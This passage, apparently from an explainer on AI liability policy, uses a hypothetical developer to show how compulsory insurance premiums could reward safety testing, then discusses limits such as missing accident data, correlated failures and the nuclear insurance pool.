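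Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money for victims and could encourage care before an accident. Suppose Tarnwood had to insure itself against the $1 billion accident. With a 10 percent chance of an accident, an insurer would need a premium of at least $100 million. The extra tests reduce the chance to 2 percent, so $20 million would be enough. Tarnwood would save $80 million in premiums by spending $40 million on tests. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect those tests, because it would lose money if they were poor.

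Premiums can reflect a developer's risk only if the insurer can tell a 10 percent risk from a 2 percent one, and nobody has decades of AI accidents to learn from. Insurers also rely on accidents happening separately. If thousands of businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere on the same day, the claims all arrive at once. The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power. It makes reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, up to a limit of roughly $16 billion in all. Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. For harm on that scale, neither damages nor premiums can make a developer bear the full cost.
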